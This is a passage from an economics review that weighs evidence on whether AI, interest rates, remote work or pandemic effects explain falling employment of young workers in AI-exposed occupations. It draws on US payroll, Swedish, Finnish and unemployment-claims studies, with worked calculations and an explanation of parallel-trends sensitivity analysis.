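Job adverts, however, began falling early enough for interest rates to be the cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet counted more than 238 million US postings collected by the data company Lightcast. Postings in the quintile most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. They argue that employment fell later because firms stopped replacing people who left.

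To explain why the fall shows up among the young, they imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. It hires nobody for a year, at any level of seniority, and dismisses nobody. With 100 workers at each age, and 65-year-olds retiring on their next birthday, the numbers are:

| Age | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 100 | 0 |
| 23 to 25 | 300 | 300 |
| 22 to 25 together | 400 | 300 |
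| 26 to 30 | 500 | 500 |
| 31 to 65 | 3,500 | 3,500 |

Everyone is a year older, so each age group loses its oldest members and gains the oldest members of the group below. The youngest group has no group below it, so it shrinks by 25 per cent, although the occupation has lost only 2.3 per cent of its workforce and the employer has not singled out young workers.

If hiring froze equally in every occupation, and people started exposed and unexposed work at the same age, employment would fall equally in both. Iscenko and Curto Millet reply that hiring slowed most in exposed occupations. Differences in starting age could also open a gap. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, whereas a warehouse may recruit at 18. In a year-long freeze, the warehouse's 21-year-olds turn 22 and keep its 22–25 group level, while an office that hires only graduates loses a quarter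 of its 22–25 group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this difference in entry ages and checked whether it explained the divergence. They found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, though the sample for that age group is small and volatile. Entry ages in these groups are more alike, so the difference cannot be the whole explanation.

The length of the decline gives a further test. If the occupation in the table returns to normal hiring after its one-year freeze, the missing 22-year-olds would be 23 the next year, 24 the year after, and so on. The youngest group would stay 25 per cent below its old level until the missing workers would have turned 26, and then recover. A single freeze in 2022 would therefore produce a constant shortfall for several years. In the payroll records, the shortfall grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to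 19 per cent in June 2026.

A lasting cut in hiring fits better, and it need not be large. If the occupation hired a fixed share *h* fewer 22-year-olds every year, after three and a half years it would have lost about 3.5 × *h* of its four youngest year groups. A shortfall of 19 per cent then requires:

*h* = 0.19 × 4 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.22

Hiring that stayed about 22 per cent lower than otherwise would be enough. The ageing argument explains why a general cut in hiring shows up most strongly in the youngest group's figures. It does not explain why firms cut hiring, and AI could be a reason as much as interest rates.

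### Testing the interest-rate explanation

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations with one regression. They compared the percentage change in each occupation's employment of 22–25-year-olds, from November 2022 to June 2026, between the quintiles of occupations most and least exposed to AI. They then added controls to compare occupations with similar characteristics. The sample is the panel of firms that goes back to 2018. The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

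| Control | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | −0.26 to −0.10 |
| Share of college graduates | −0.091 | −0.19 to +0.01 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −0.152 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −0.173 | −0.25 to −0.09 |
| Rates, graduates and remote adverts together | −0.080 | −0.19 to +0.03 |

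An estimate of −0.179 means that the change in employment was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one. With all three controls included, the estimate is no longer statistically significant, but its range includes both zero and the original estimate, so the result does not show that the effect disappears.

Controlling for interest rates changes almost nothing. This isn't strong evidence against Iscenko and Curto Millet's explanation, because the control mostly reflects industries that produce goods. The control is the index of past rate changes from a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner.

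The 2022 rate rises may have affected jobs differently from earlier ones. They followed a boom in which technology firms had hired heavily, and investors who had funded unprofitable software companies became more cautious. If the older index gives programmers a low score, controlling for it cannot remove from the estimate any harm the 2022 rises did to programmers. The estimate would stay at −0.178 whether rates had no effect or the index missed their effect. The index also covers workers of all ages, and young workers may be more sensitive to rates.

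Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same 2020 paper to support their own argument, because it found that rate changes affected workers in easily automated tasks more. But "easily automated" in a 2020 paper cannot refer to what language models do.

Two other checks do not depend on the index. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations, the estimate hardly changed (−0.190, against −0.193 in the corresponding full sample), and when they removed technology firms, it was −0.166. The end of the technology boom and the tax change for software development should have hit these occupations and firms hardest, so neither can explain most of the gap. The gap also kept growing after interest rates peaked and began to fall, although firms may take years to respond to rate changes.

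Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, estimated the interest-rate effect with government records that link workers to employers. The records give workers' industries but not their occupations, so Tucker compared combinations of industry and state. In the fifth most exposed to AI, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Tucker then estimated how each industry group responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy and found that exposed industries are not especially sensitive on average. Rate shocks up to 2023 could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline by mid-2025, or at most 3 of the 12 points.

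Industry is a rougher measure of AI exposure than occupation, because a programmer at a bank counts as a finance worker in the industry records and a receptionist at a software company counts as a software worker. Even so, these records also showed a sizeable gap, which is reassuring because they come from a different source and define exposure differently.

Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. The rate is hires divided by employment, and employment had shrunk, so the rate could recover without the number of hires returning to its earlier level. A group of 100 workers that hires 40 people a year has a rate of 40 per cent, and a group of 88 that hires 35 has almost the same rate.

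### Education as a confounder or a channel

The share of graduates is the only control that cuts the estimate roughly in half, from −0.179 to −0.091. The estimate with this control is better if education is a confounder, but the one without it is better if education is a channel through which AI acts.

The pandemic might be the confounder. If school and university closures left graduates less well prepared, and employers therefore hired fewer of them, occupations that need degrees would have lost young workers even without AI.

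If education is a channel, young workers should have lost most in jobs that rely on the codified knowledge schools teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored jobs on this reliance and found weaker growth among young workers in high-scoring jobs. But this pattern, too, lost statistical significance once they controlled for the share of graduates, so it cannot establish whether education is a channel.

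Comparing occupations with similar levels of education is more informative. Where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and shrank in the most exposed, a gap visible among workers up to age 30. A shock to the quality of graduates cannot easily explain a decline in jobs that mostly employ people without degrees. Where more than 70 per cent of workers have a degree, employment of young workers fell by similar amounts in more and less exposed occupations. That fits a problem common to all graduate work, but nearly all these occupations are at least somewhat exposed to AI, so there are few unexposed ones to compare them with.

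*Class of 2026*, a report by the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, finds that unemployment rose over three years among both young graduates and young workers without degrees. Those without degrees are considerably less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, and the institute concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. But unemployment rates by education cover workers in all kinds of occupations, so they can show a general slowdown but can't rule out an additional loss in exposed jobs.

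### Comparing young workers within the same firm

Controls for occupations do not help if young programmers work mostly for companies that borrowed heavily and then froze all hiring. Firm-by-month effects remove such shocks. For each age group, the model that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used is:

log(expected employment) = firm × quintile effect + firm × month effect + γ

The first term is a firm's usual number of workers in each exposure quintile. The second is whatever changed employment in all of that firm's quintiles in a given month. γ is the remaining change in a more exposed quintile relative to the least exposed one, measured from November 2022. The estimates come from a Poisson regression, which can handle months when a group has no workers.

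Suppose a company has 40 young analysts and 40 young warehouse workers. If a hiring freeze reduces both groups to 30, the firm-by-month effect absorbs the entire loss and γ is zero. If the number of analysts falls to 30 but the number of warehouse workers falls only to 36, γ is log(0.75 ÷ 0.90) = −0.18, a relative loss of 17 per cent. AI could have caused this loss, or expensive credit may have led the company to cancel projects that needed analysts.

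Controls for firm-wide shocks can also remove part of AI's effect. If a company that runs call centres loses its business to chatbots and shrinks in every department, the model treats the decline as a shock to the firm. The sample also includes only firms that employed at least one young worker in every exposure quintile, which excludes a software start-up with only programmers and designers. Such firms may be among those that higher interest rates hurt most.

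In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, their reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that, with firm-by-month effects, the relative decline among the most exposed young workers became statistically significant only in 2024. They accept that the earlier falls are probably due at least partly to other causes. They thereby concede much of the timing objection, since a decline that starts in 2024 leaves companies a year or more after ChatGPT's release to obtain suitable tools and reorganise work. Their within-firm result also differs from Tucker's, which shows an immediate drop in hires after the release. The difference may arise because Tucker's industry figures still contain firm-wide shocks.

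The estimated within-firm decline is sensitive to how the researchers prepare the data. In the reply, it was about 16 per cent by October 2025. In the August 2026 version, which uses improved occupation codes and looser sample rules, the decline by June 2026 is 6.8 log points (6.6 per cent) for the most exposed quintile and 11.3 log points (10.7 per cent) for the second most exposed. If exposure alone determined the loss, the most exposed quintile would have the larger decline. The estimate for that quintile is about a third of the gap between occupations in the full sample, so much of that gap may reflect which firms young exposed workers were in.

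### The pandemic boom and the years before ChatGPT

In the panel that starts in 2018, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed quintile, from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020. This rise came before any chatbot could have affected it. Relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

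The boom had reversed by about November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline had only been a return to normal, it should have stopped then. It continued for more than three years, which is a good reason to reject the simplest version of the boom explanation.

The pace of the decline is harder to reconcile with a new cause arriving in November 2022. The exposed group lost ground at an average of about 0.45 points a month before ChatGPT (13 points in 29 months) and about 0.40 points a month after it (17 points in 43 months). The end of the boom may have driven the first part of the decline, with AI taking over just as the boom's effects ran out. Alternatively, a single slow cause may have been at work throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name disrupted education and working from home as plausible contributors alongside AI. Frank and colleagues' finding that exposed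 occupations were already weakening in early 2022 also points to an early start.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work spread in 2020 and affected largely the same office jobs as AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) ranks 683 occupations by their exposure to AI and by the share of job adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day of remote work. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

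Their argument for why remote work might reduce junior hiring is that a firm hires a beginner partly as an investment. In their model, the value of a junior worker to the firm is:

value of a junior = (net output − wage + λ × value of a senior) ÷ (*r* + λ + δ)

Net output is what the junior produces minus the senior time spent on supervision. λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, δ is the rate at which they leave, and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future income. Remote work makes supervision take more senior time and slows learning, which lowers λ.

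To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a junior's net output just covers the wage, a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, λ is 0.2, and *r* and δ add up to 0.2. The junior is then worth 20,000 ÷ 0.4 = $50,000. If learning slows and λ falls to 0.15, the junior's value drops to about $43,000. If supervision also takes another $4,000 of senior time a year, the value drops to about $31,000, and the firm will fill more of its vacancies with experienced people.

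Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires, taken mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They measured the share of new hires in junior positions and the share of adverts asking for no more than three years' experience. AI exposure and remote-work exposure, each used alone, gave almost the same result. Exposure two standard deviations higher on either measure predicted a fall of about 4 to 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025, and about 3 points in the share of adverts. For remote work, two standard deviations is roughly the difference between a construction carpenter and a financial analyst.

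The result for adverts contradicts Iscenko and Curto Millet's finding that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel. Both pairs of researchers used Lightcast adverts, but Iscenko and Curto Millet covered only the United States and relied on Lightcast's classification of seniority, which draws on job titles and descriptions. The parallel fall may therefore depend on how one defines a junior job.

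When Lambert and Schindler put both exposures into the same regression, the remote-work estimate barely moved, while the AI estimate shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. A regression can only separate two such similar measures by using occupations where they differ. Bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks, for example, are fairly exposed to AI but do little work from home, while lawyers and therapists are the reverse. With so few of these occupations, the more precisely measured exposure tends to get the larger estimate. Here that is remote work, which is measured from real job adverts, while AI exposure is measured from ratings of tasks. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result.

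Lambert and Schindler also looked at which firms had adopted remote work, instead of relying on exposure to it. They matched firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, and found that those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than those that had not. This is better evidence for an effect of remote work than the occupation scores, although firms that offered remote work may have differed in other ways, such as in how fast they had grown during the pandemic. Lambert and Schindler could not run the same test for AI because they had no equally detailed record of which firms had adopted it. They say that their results do not rule out strong effects of AI.

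Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the joint regression on the ADP payrolls and found the opposite result. The table shows the change in the junior share of new hires compared with 2019, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

| Exposure | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.59 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −0.85 | −1.52 |
| Remote work | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.28 | +0.05 | +0.59 |

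In the payroll records, AI exposure predicts the decline and remote work does not. However, this analysis defines "junior" by age, which payroll records contain, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the position and the worker's career history. A 40-year-old who changes careers and starts at the bottom is junior by their definition but not in the payroll analysis.

The AI estimate for 2018, four years before ChatGPT, is clearly negative. This means that 2019 was an unusually good year for young people in exposed jobs, so measuring from 2019 makes the later decline look larger. Measured from 2018, the AI estimate is close to zero in 2022 (−0.05) and reaches −0.93 in 2025. This decline is smaller, but nearly all of it comes after 2022.

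The timing of the decline in junior hiring does not settle the question either. The economist David Deming, in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning, places the start of the relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler describe the same series as turning downwards in late 2022. Either date is about two years after offices closed, a delay that the remote-work explanation has to account for. Employers may have been slow to discover that beginners were learning less.

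Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. Earlier research suggests that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If remote work made it easier to hand tasks to software, controlling for remote work would remove part of AI's effect from the estimate, just as controlling for education might.

### The effect on total employment

Even if AI caused the entire decline among exposed young workers, the effect on the whole labour market would be small. Atkinson and Yamco divided occupations into three groups by AI exposure in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas based on the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Among 20–24-year-olds, the share employed in the most exposed group fell from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent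 in September 2025.

People of this age make up about 9 per cent of the labour force. Even if everyone behind the fall of 0.9 points had become unemployed, this group's losses would have raised the national unemployment rate by at most 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.1 percentage points. The payroll figures suggest a larger loss of exposed jobs, partly because the ADP sample differs from the national workforce, but they too show that growth in other jobs offset most of the loss.

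Atkinson and Yamco found no rise in layoffs among young workers in AI-exposed jobs. Fewer people were moving into these jobs directly from outside the labour force, which is consistent with the payroll evidence on hiring. This decline is hard to see in unemployment statistics by occupation, because they classify unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who worked in a café while studying and never found a programming job is counted as an unemployed café worker.

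## Testing whether the decline began with rate rises or with ChatGPT

The index of past sensitivity to interest rates may not fit the rate rises of 2022, so some researchers have used the timing of events instead. Credit became more expensive in the United States about eight months before ChatGPT's release, and in Sweden about seven months before. If work exposed to AI fell behind during those months, ChatGPT cannot have caused that early fall. An analyst can compare that fall with what happened after the release.

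A decline that began in the summer of 2022 must at first have had a cause other than ChatGPT, which was released that November. If the decline began in 2023, it could come from AI or from the delayed effects of higher interest rates.

### Job advertisements in Sweden

Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, applied this idea to 4.6 million job advertisements published between January 2020 and February 2026 on Platsbanken, the job board of the Swedish public employment service. They counted the ads for each occupation in each month. To measure exposure they used DAIOE, an index that turns AI systems' results on benchmark tests into scores for Swedish occupations. Their exposed group is the top quarter of occupations, which includes writers, statisticians, economists and software developers. The equation has two dates instead of one:

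log(ads) = occupation effect + month effect + β₁ × (exposed × from April 2022) + β₂ × (exposed × from December 2022)

β₁, the rate term, is the change in exposed ads relative to other ads after the Riksbank's first rise. β₂, the ChatGPT term, is any further change after the chatbot's release. From December 2022 both apply, so the total gap is β₁ + β₂.

The rate term was −0.127, a fall of about 12 per cent, and was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The ChatGPT term was −0.062, a fall of about 6 per cent, with p = 0.11. If ChatGPT had no effect, an estimate at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in nine.

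A study with only the ChatGPT date would have reached a very different answer, and the published figures are enough to calculate it. They imply the following gap between exposed and other ads:

| Period | Months | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to March 2022 | 27 | 0 |
| April to November 2022 | 8 | −0.127 |
| December 2022 to February 2026 | 39 | −0.189 |

An equation with one date compares the average gap after that date with the average gap before it. The 35 months before December 2022 include the eight in which exposed ads had already fallen behind:

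average gap before = 8 × (−0.127) ÷ 35 = −0.029

ChatGPT term on its own = −0.189 − (−0.029) = −0.160

Leaving out the rate term would therefore raise the apparent effect of ChatGPT from about 6 per cent to about 15 per cent. The same arithmetic gives −0.178 for an equation with only the April date, the same figure Lodefalk and colleagues report.

The rate term is not robust either. When the researchers let the exposed group follow its own straight-line trend, the rate term shrank to −0.068 and the ChatGPT term rose to +0.018, and neither was significant. When they gave each broad group of occupations its own month effects, the rate term was −0.039 and the ChatGPT term −0.032, and again neither was significant. A gradual decline in ads for exposed jobs since 2020, or a general slump in professional work, would fit the data about as well as a sudden drop in April 2022.

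The choice of exposure score matters even more. Lodefalk and colleagues repeated the analysis with the β score of Eloundou and colleagues instead of DAIOE, and the result reversed. The rate term became −0.022 and was no longer significant, while the ChatGPT term became −0.096 (p = 0.025). The two scores put 85 per cent of occupations in the same exposure quarter, so reclassifying the other 15 per cent moved most of the decline from before ChatGPT to after it. The researchers suggest that DAIOE covers a wider range of AI, including image generation and older systems, whereas the β score measures what language models can do. If so, the β score is the better measure of exposure to ChatGPT, and the analysis using it dates most of the decline to after ChatGPT's release.

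Lodefalk and colleagues also checked whether exposed occupations are unusually sensitive to interest rates. They compared each occupation's ads in May to November 2022 with its ads in January to March, and found no correlation between the fall and the exposure score (r = 0.04). They take this to mean that rates and AI work through separate channels. But the result seems inconsistent with a rate term of −0.127, which means that ads for exposed occupations fell further in those same months. The different baselines may explain this. The correlation uses the fall from early 2022, whereas the rate term uses the fall from the average of the previous 27 months, so part of the gap may have opened before April 2022.

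### Young workers in Sweden and Finland

Job ads show how many vacancies employers announce but not whom they hire. To study hiring, Lodefalk and colleagues used the monthly declarations that every Swedish employer sends to the tax authority, from January 2019 to June 2025. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used US payrolls, they compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same employer in the same month. They again used both the April and December 2022 dates.

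Averaged over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed jobs was only 1 per cent lower. The average is small because the decline came later in the period. In the event study, which sets the first half of 2022 to zero, the gap for this age group was slightly positive in 2023, −2.9 per cent in the first half of 2024 and −5.5 per cent in the first half of 2025. The gap for workers aged 26 to 30 followed a similar path, reaching −4.9 per cent, while employment of workers over 50 rose by 1.3 per cent. In the University of Chicago publication ProMarket, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues add that nearly all of the youngest group's decline came from reduced hiring.

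A fall that begins in 2024 is hard to blame on a rate rise in April 2022, particularly as the Riksbank began cutting rates in May 2024. In a reply published through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the US payroll researchers also date the start of the within-firm decline in the US to 2024.

A weakness of the Swedish estimates, however, is that exposed and less exposed jobs were already moving differently before 2022 in all six age groups. Lodefalk and colleagues attribute this to the sample size, since even tiny differences become statistically significant with 11 to 30 million observations per group. The differences before 2022 reached 1.6 per cent, larger than the average effect after ChatGPT but much smaller than the 5.5 per cent in 2025. For the young, the earlier trend pointed slightly upwards, so extending it would make the later fall look larger. For the over-50s, extending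 the earlier trend gives a rise of 1.9 per cent, more than the 1.3 per cent observed, so AI need not have contributed to their gain.

The researchers also ran a placebo test with an invented start date of July 2022 and found no lasting decline until 2024. But this test uses the same reference period as the main event study and produces the same numbers for 2024 and 2025, so it adds little new evidence.

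The most serious problem is the occupation codes. These come from an annual register that ends in 2023, so workers in 2024 and 2025 keep the code they had in 2023 or earlier. The share of workers with no code at all rises from about 10 per cent in 2023 to 15 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. A student who worked in a shop in 2023 and became a programmer in 2024 is still coded as a shop assistant, so her new employer seems to have gained a less exposed worker and no programmer. Such errors should make the decline look larger, because new programmers like her are counted in the less exposed group instead of the exposed one. Lodefalk and colleagues argue the opposite, that the errors make the decline look smaller.

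Outdated codes mostly affect people who have recently started work or changed occupation, and most of them are young. The errors begin in 2024, the same year as the measured decline. The researchers acknowledge, in the caption to one chart, that missing codes account for part of the acceleration. They add that only 13 per cent of young people who first appeared in the data in 2023 worked in the most exposed quarter of occupations, compared with 28 per cent of all workers, which suggests that few of the missing newcomers belong there. But people often take less exposed jobs before they finish their studies, so this figure is weak evidence about graduates who start their careers in 2024. Freezing the codes at 2021 and checking whether a false decline appears in 2022 and 2023 would show how large the error is.

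The 5.5 per cent fall is also in the average of log(workers + 1) across employers, not in the number of jobs, and about 70 per cent of the cells for this age group contain no workers. The raw count of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of jobs fell by 44 per cent between October 2022 and early 2025, against 11 per cent in less exposed jobs. The 44 per cent fall is several times the one in the US payroll records, which is another sign that missing codes distort the figures.

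*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) repeated the US analysis with Finland's national income register, using the same exposure score and firm-by-month effects. The data run to September 2025 and cover about 1.3 million private-sector workers a month in occupations that have an exposure score. Employment of people aged 26 to 30 fell after 2022, but by similar amounts in the jobs most and least exposed to AI. In comparisons within firms, employment of young workers had, if anything, risen in the more exposed jobs.

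Finnish employers had access to the same AI tools, and 37 per cent of employed people reported using generative AI at work in 2025. Employers also faced higher borrowing costs after the European Central Bank began raising rates in July 2022. So neither shock was enough to produce a gap there.

Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that weak employment protection lets US firms reorganise faster. This does not fit the US evidence well, because young Americans in exposed jobs lost ground through reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and Finnish firms are as free as American ones not to hire. Denmark, like the US, has weak protection but shows no such effect. The age at which people start graduate careers may matter more. Only about 20 per cent of Finns who enter a bachelor's programme do so straight after school, against more than 90 per cent of Americans. Fewer Finns aged 22 to 25 have therefore begun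 graduate careers, but that cannot explain the result for 26–30-year-olds.

Differences in method do not seem to explain why the Finnish and Swedish results differ. In the ProMarket article, Lodefalk and colleagues report that the Swedish decline barely changed when they reweighted their data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the Finnish study's exposure measure. But reweighting would not correct outdated occupation codes.

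### US unemployment claims since 2015

In the October 2026 version of their study, Frank and colleagues looked for the turning point in US unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. The records list each claimant's last occupation as one of 22 broad groups, from construction (the least exposed to AI) to computing and mathematics (the most). The researchers approximated the risk of unemployment for each group, state and month by comparing the number of claimants with the number of workers in the group. This risk is usually 20 to 80 per cent lower in exposed occupations. The gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025.

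Frank and colleagues used a break-point search to date the change without choosing a date in advance. The search divides a series into stretches, placing the cuts where they leave the least variation around each stretch's average. A penalty for each extra cut limits the number of cuts. The researchers searched five exposure groups separately and found breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 in all five. The three most exposed groups had another break between April and June 2023, after which their risk levelled off or fell.

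The April 2022 break is weak evidence for the rate explanation. The researchers required at least 12 months between breaks, so after the lockdown break in April 2020, the next two could come no earlier than April 2021 and April 2022, which are exactly the dates the search found. The April 2022 break also appears in the least exposed group, so it does not mark when exposed occupations fell behind. It may only mark the end of the recovery from the pandemic. The shrinking gap between exposed and unexposed groups is better evidence for an early start.

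Frank and colleagues then asked whether interest rates could account for the shrinking gap. They added an interaction, a term that multiplies exposure by the Federal Reserve's interest rate in each month, so that the effect of exposure can change as rates change. Without the other interactions, the relevant part of the equation is:

log₁₀(unemployment risk) = … − 0.467 × exposure + 0.075 × exposure × rate

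A fully exposed occupation has 66 per cent less risk than an unexposed one when the interest rate is zero (10^−0.467 = 0.34), and 19 per cent less when the rate is 5 per cent (10^−0.092 = 0.81).

The apparent effect of ChatGPT then depends on which terms the model includes. Without the interaction between exposure and rates, the term for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release is +0.261 and highly significant, which means that the risk in a fully exposed occupation rose by about 80 per cent relative to an unexposed one. With the interaction included, the term is −0.110 and not significant.

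Frank and colleagues caution that the two explanations are almost impossible to separate in these data. The interest rate was above 3 per cent in only two months before ChatGPT's release, October and November 2022, and it stayed above that level in every month after. The model therefore has to extrapolate how high rates would have affected exposed occupations without ChatGPT, mostly from years when rates were low.

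The −0.110 is also the estimated effect of ChatGPT at an interest rate of zero, which never occurred after the release. Another term adds −0.033 for each percentage point of interest. At a rate of 5 per cent, the total is −0.275, which would mean that ChatGPT nearly halved the relative risk of unemployment in exposed occupations (10^−0.275 = 0.53). Nothing else in the evidence suggests such a benefit. More likely, the model extends the earlier link between rates and unemployment too far, and the ChatGPT terms offset the error. The insignificant term therefore does not show that AI had no effect.

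Unemployment claims also miss the group with the largest losses in other studies, because graduates who never found a first job usually cannot claim. Frank and colleagues addressed this by using LinkedIn profiles to compare each graduating class's share of newly started exposed jobs with its share of all new jobs. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost the same path in the two years after graduating. The classes of 2021 and 2022 started fewer exposed jobs, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a broader slump in graduate hiring.

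The same profiles show that the end date of a dataset can create a pattern that looks like an effect of AI. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, whereas in earlier classes such graduates had searched for less time. But the data stop in December 2024, so recent graduates with long searches were missing. When the researchers counted only jobs that started within a year of graduation, the 2023 class looked much like those of 2017 to 2019.

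### What a date or a single interest rate cannot separate

Frank and colleagues have about 1,100 combinations of state and occupation group, but the national interest rate is the same for all of them, so they have only 130 monthly values of it, with just a few large swings. The rate was near zero in 2020 and 2021, when working from home protected office staff from unemployment, and high from 2023, when that protection mattered less. Any series that was low during the pandemic and high afterwards would have produced a similar interaction.

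A decline that began before ChatGPT is evidence against ChatGPT as its first cause, but it does not identify interest rates as the cause. Lodefalk and colleagues' rate term captures everything that changed for exposed occupations from April 2022, including the end of the pandemic rebound and the energy shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the United States, the tax change for software development and the end of the technology boom came in the same months. Lambert and Schindler blame remote work, which also spread before ChatGPT.

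The two-date equation also assumes that whatever happened between April and November 2022 continued at the same strength until 2026. But Swedish rates kept rising until September 2023, when they reached 4 per cent, and began to fall in May 2024. The effect of expensive credit on exposed ads may therefore have changed after November 2022, and the equation cannot separate such a change from an effect of ChatGPT. If the credit effect became 50 per cent larger, it would account for the whole gap of −0.189 (1.5 × −0.127 = −0.19), leaving nothing for ChatGPT. If it became 50 per cent smaller, ChatGPT's share would be about −0.125, twice the published estimate.

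AI's gradual improvement causes a further problem. According to the evaluation group METR, whose figures Frank and colleagues cite, the length of task that leading models can complete half the time doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. A term that equals 0 before December 2022 and 1 afterwards suits a sudden, lasting change. If the change is gradual, the term gives an average, which can be far below the latest value. In the Swedish employment data, the average was −1.0 per cent and the latest value −5.5 per cent. An event study handles slow growth better, but it needs a long stretch of data after the release, which gives more confounders time to appear.

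Some of AI's effect could also have come before ChatGPT if employers anticipated the technology and hired more cautiously. The two-date equation would attribute that effect to interest rates, biasing the test against AI. Anticipation is unlikely to explain much of the decline in 2022, though. Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which employers who learned how much office work AI could automate revised their beliefs but not their hiring plans. Few employers in the spring of 2022 would have known as much as those in the experiment.

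### Four ways of allowing for interest rates

The studies so far have handled interest rates in four ways. The table compares their estimates of AI's effect before and after each adjustment. A negative number means fewer jobs or ads in every row but the last, where a positive number means more unemployment.

| Adjustment | Study and outcome | Before | After | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
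| Occupation's past sensitivity to rates | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US jobs at ages 22–25 | −0.179 | −0.178 | May miss how the 2022 rises affected office work |
| Firm-by-month effects | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US jobs at ages 22–25 | −0.179 | −0.068 (different sample) | Leaves in shocks that hit some jobs within a firm harder |
| Two dates | Lodefalk and colleagues, Swedish job ads | −0.16 | −0.062 | Assumes a constant effect of rates after April 2022 |
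| Exposure × interest rate | Frank and colleagues, US unemployment claims | +0.261 | −0.110 | The rate can stand in for anything else that moved with it |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Unemployment claims count people who lost a job, while the payroll figures reflect young people whom firms never hired. Job ads fall when vacancies fall, even if employment stays steady.

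The sensitivity index is more likely to overstate AI's effect, and the rate interaction to understate it. With the index, the estimate for AI still includes any harm that the 2022 rate rises did in new ways. That harm could be large if, as Iscenko and Curto Millet argue, exposed sectors depend heavily on cheap credit. The rate interaction attributes to interest rates every change in the exposure gap that happened to move with the rate, including any effect of AI that grew while rates were high.

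Firm-by-month effects can overstate AI's impact because they don't remove shocks to particular jobs, or understate it because they remove company-wide losses to AI. The two-date equation can also err in either direction, depending on whether the effect of rates later grew or faded.

The period after rates began to fall is more informative than any of these adjustments. The US gap for young workers kept growing during that period, which is evidence against interest rates being the main cause of the later part of the decline. It does not help much to explain the early part, which the evidence from 2022 suggests had little to do with ChatGPT.

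### How large a departure from parallel trends would overturn a result

Most event studies test for a pre-trend and, if they find none, assume that parallel trends hold exactly. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, instead allow for a range of departures from parallel trends. They use the movements before the event to limit how far the two groups could have drifted apart afterwards if the event had not happened, and then check whether an effect remains.

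In one version of their method, the researcher looks at how much the gap between the groups changed from each period to the next before the event, and takes the largest change. The drift after the event may be at most M times that size in any one period. The software guide moderndid's *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis* writes the rule as:

|δ(t+1) − δ(t)| ≤ M × largest |δ(s+1) − δ(s)| before the event

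δ is the difference between the groups that would have existed anyway. M = 0 restores exact parallel trends, and the guide calls M = 1, where later shocks can be as large as the worst earlier one, a natural benchmark.

For example, suppose that the gap between exposed and other jobs moved by at most 1 point a quarter before ChatGPT, and was −6 points three quarters after it. With M = 1, the groups could have drifted 3 points apart without AI, so AI's effect lies between −9 and −3. With M = 2, they could have drifted 6 points apart, so the effect lies between −12 and 0. The *breakdown value*, the smallest M at which the range includes zero, is therefore 2. Real applications also allow for sampling error, which widens the range and lowers the breakdown value.

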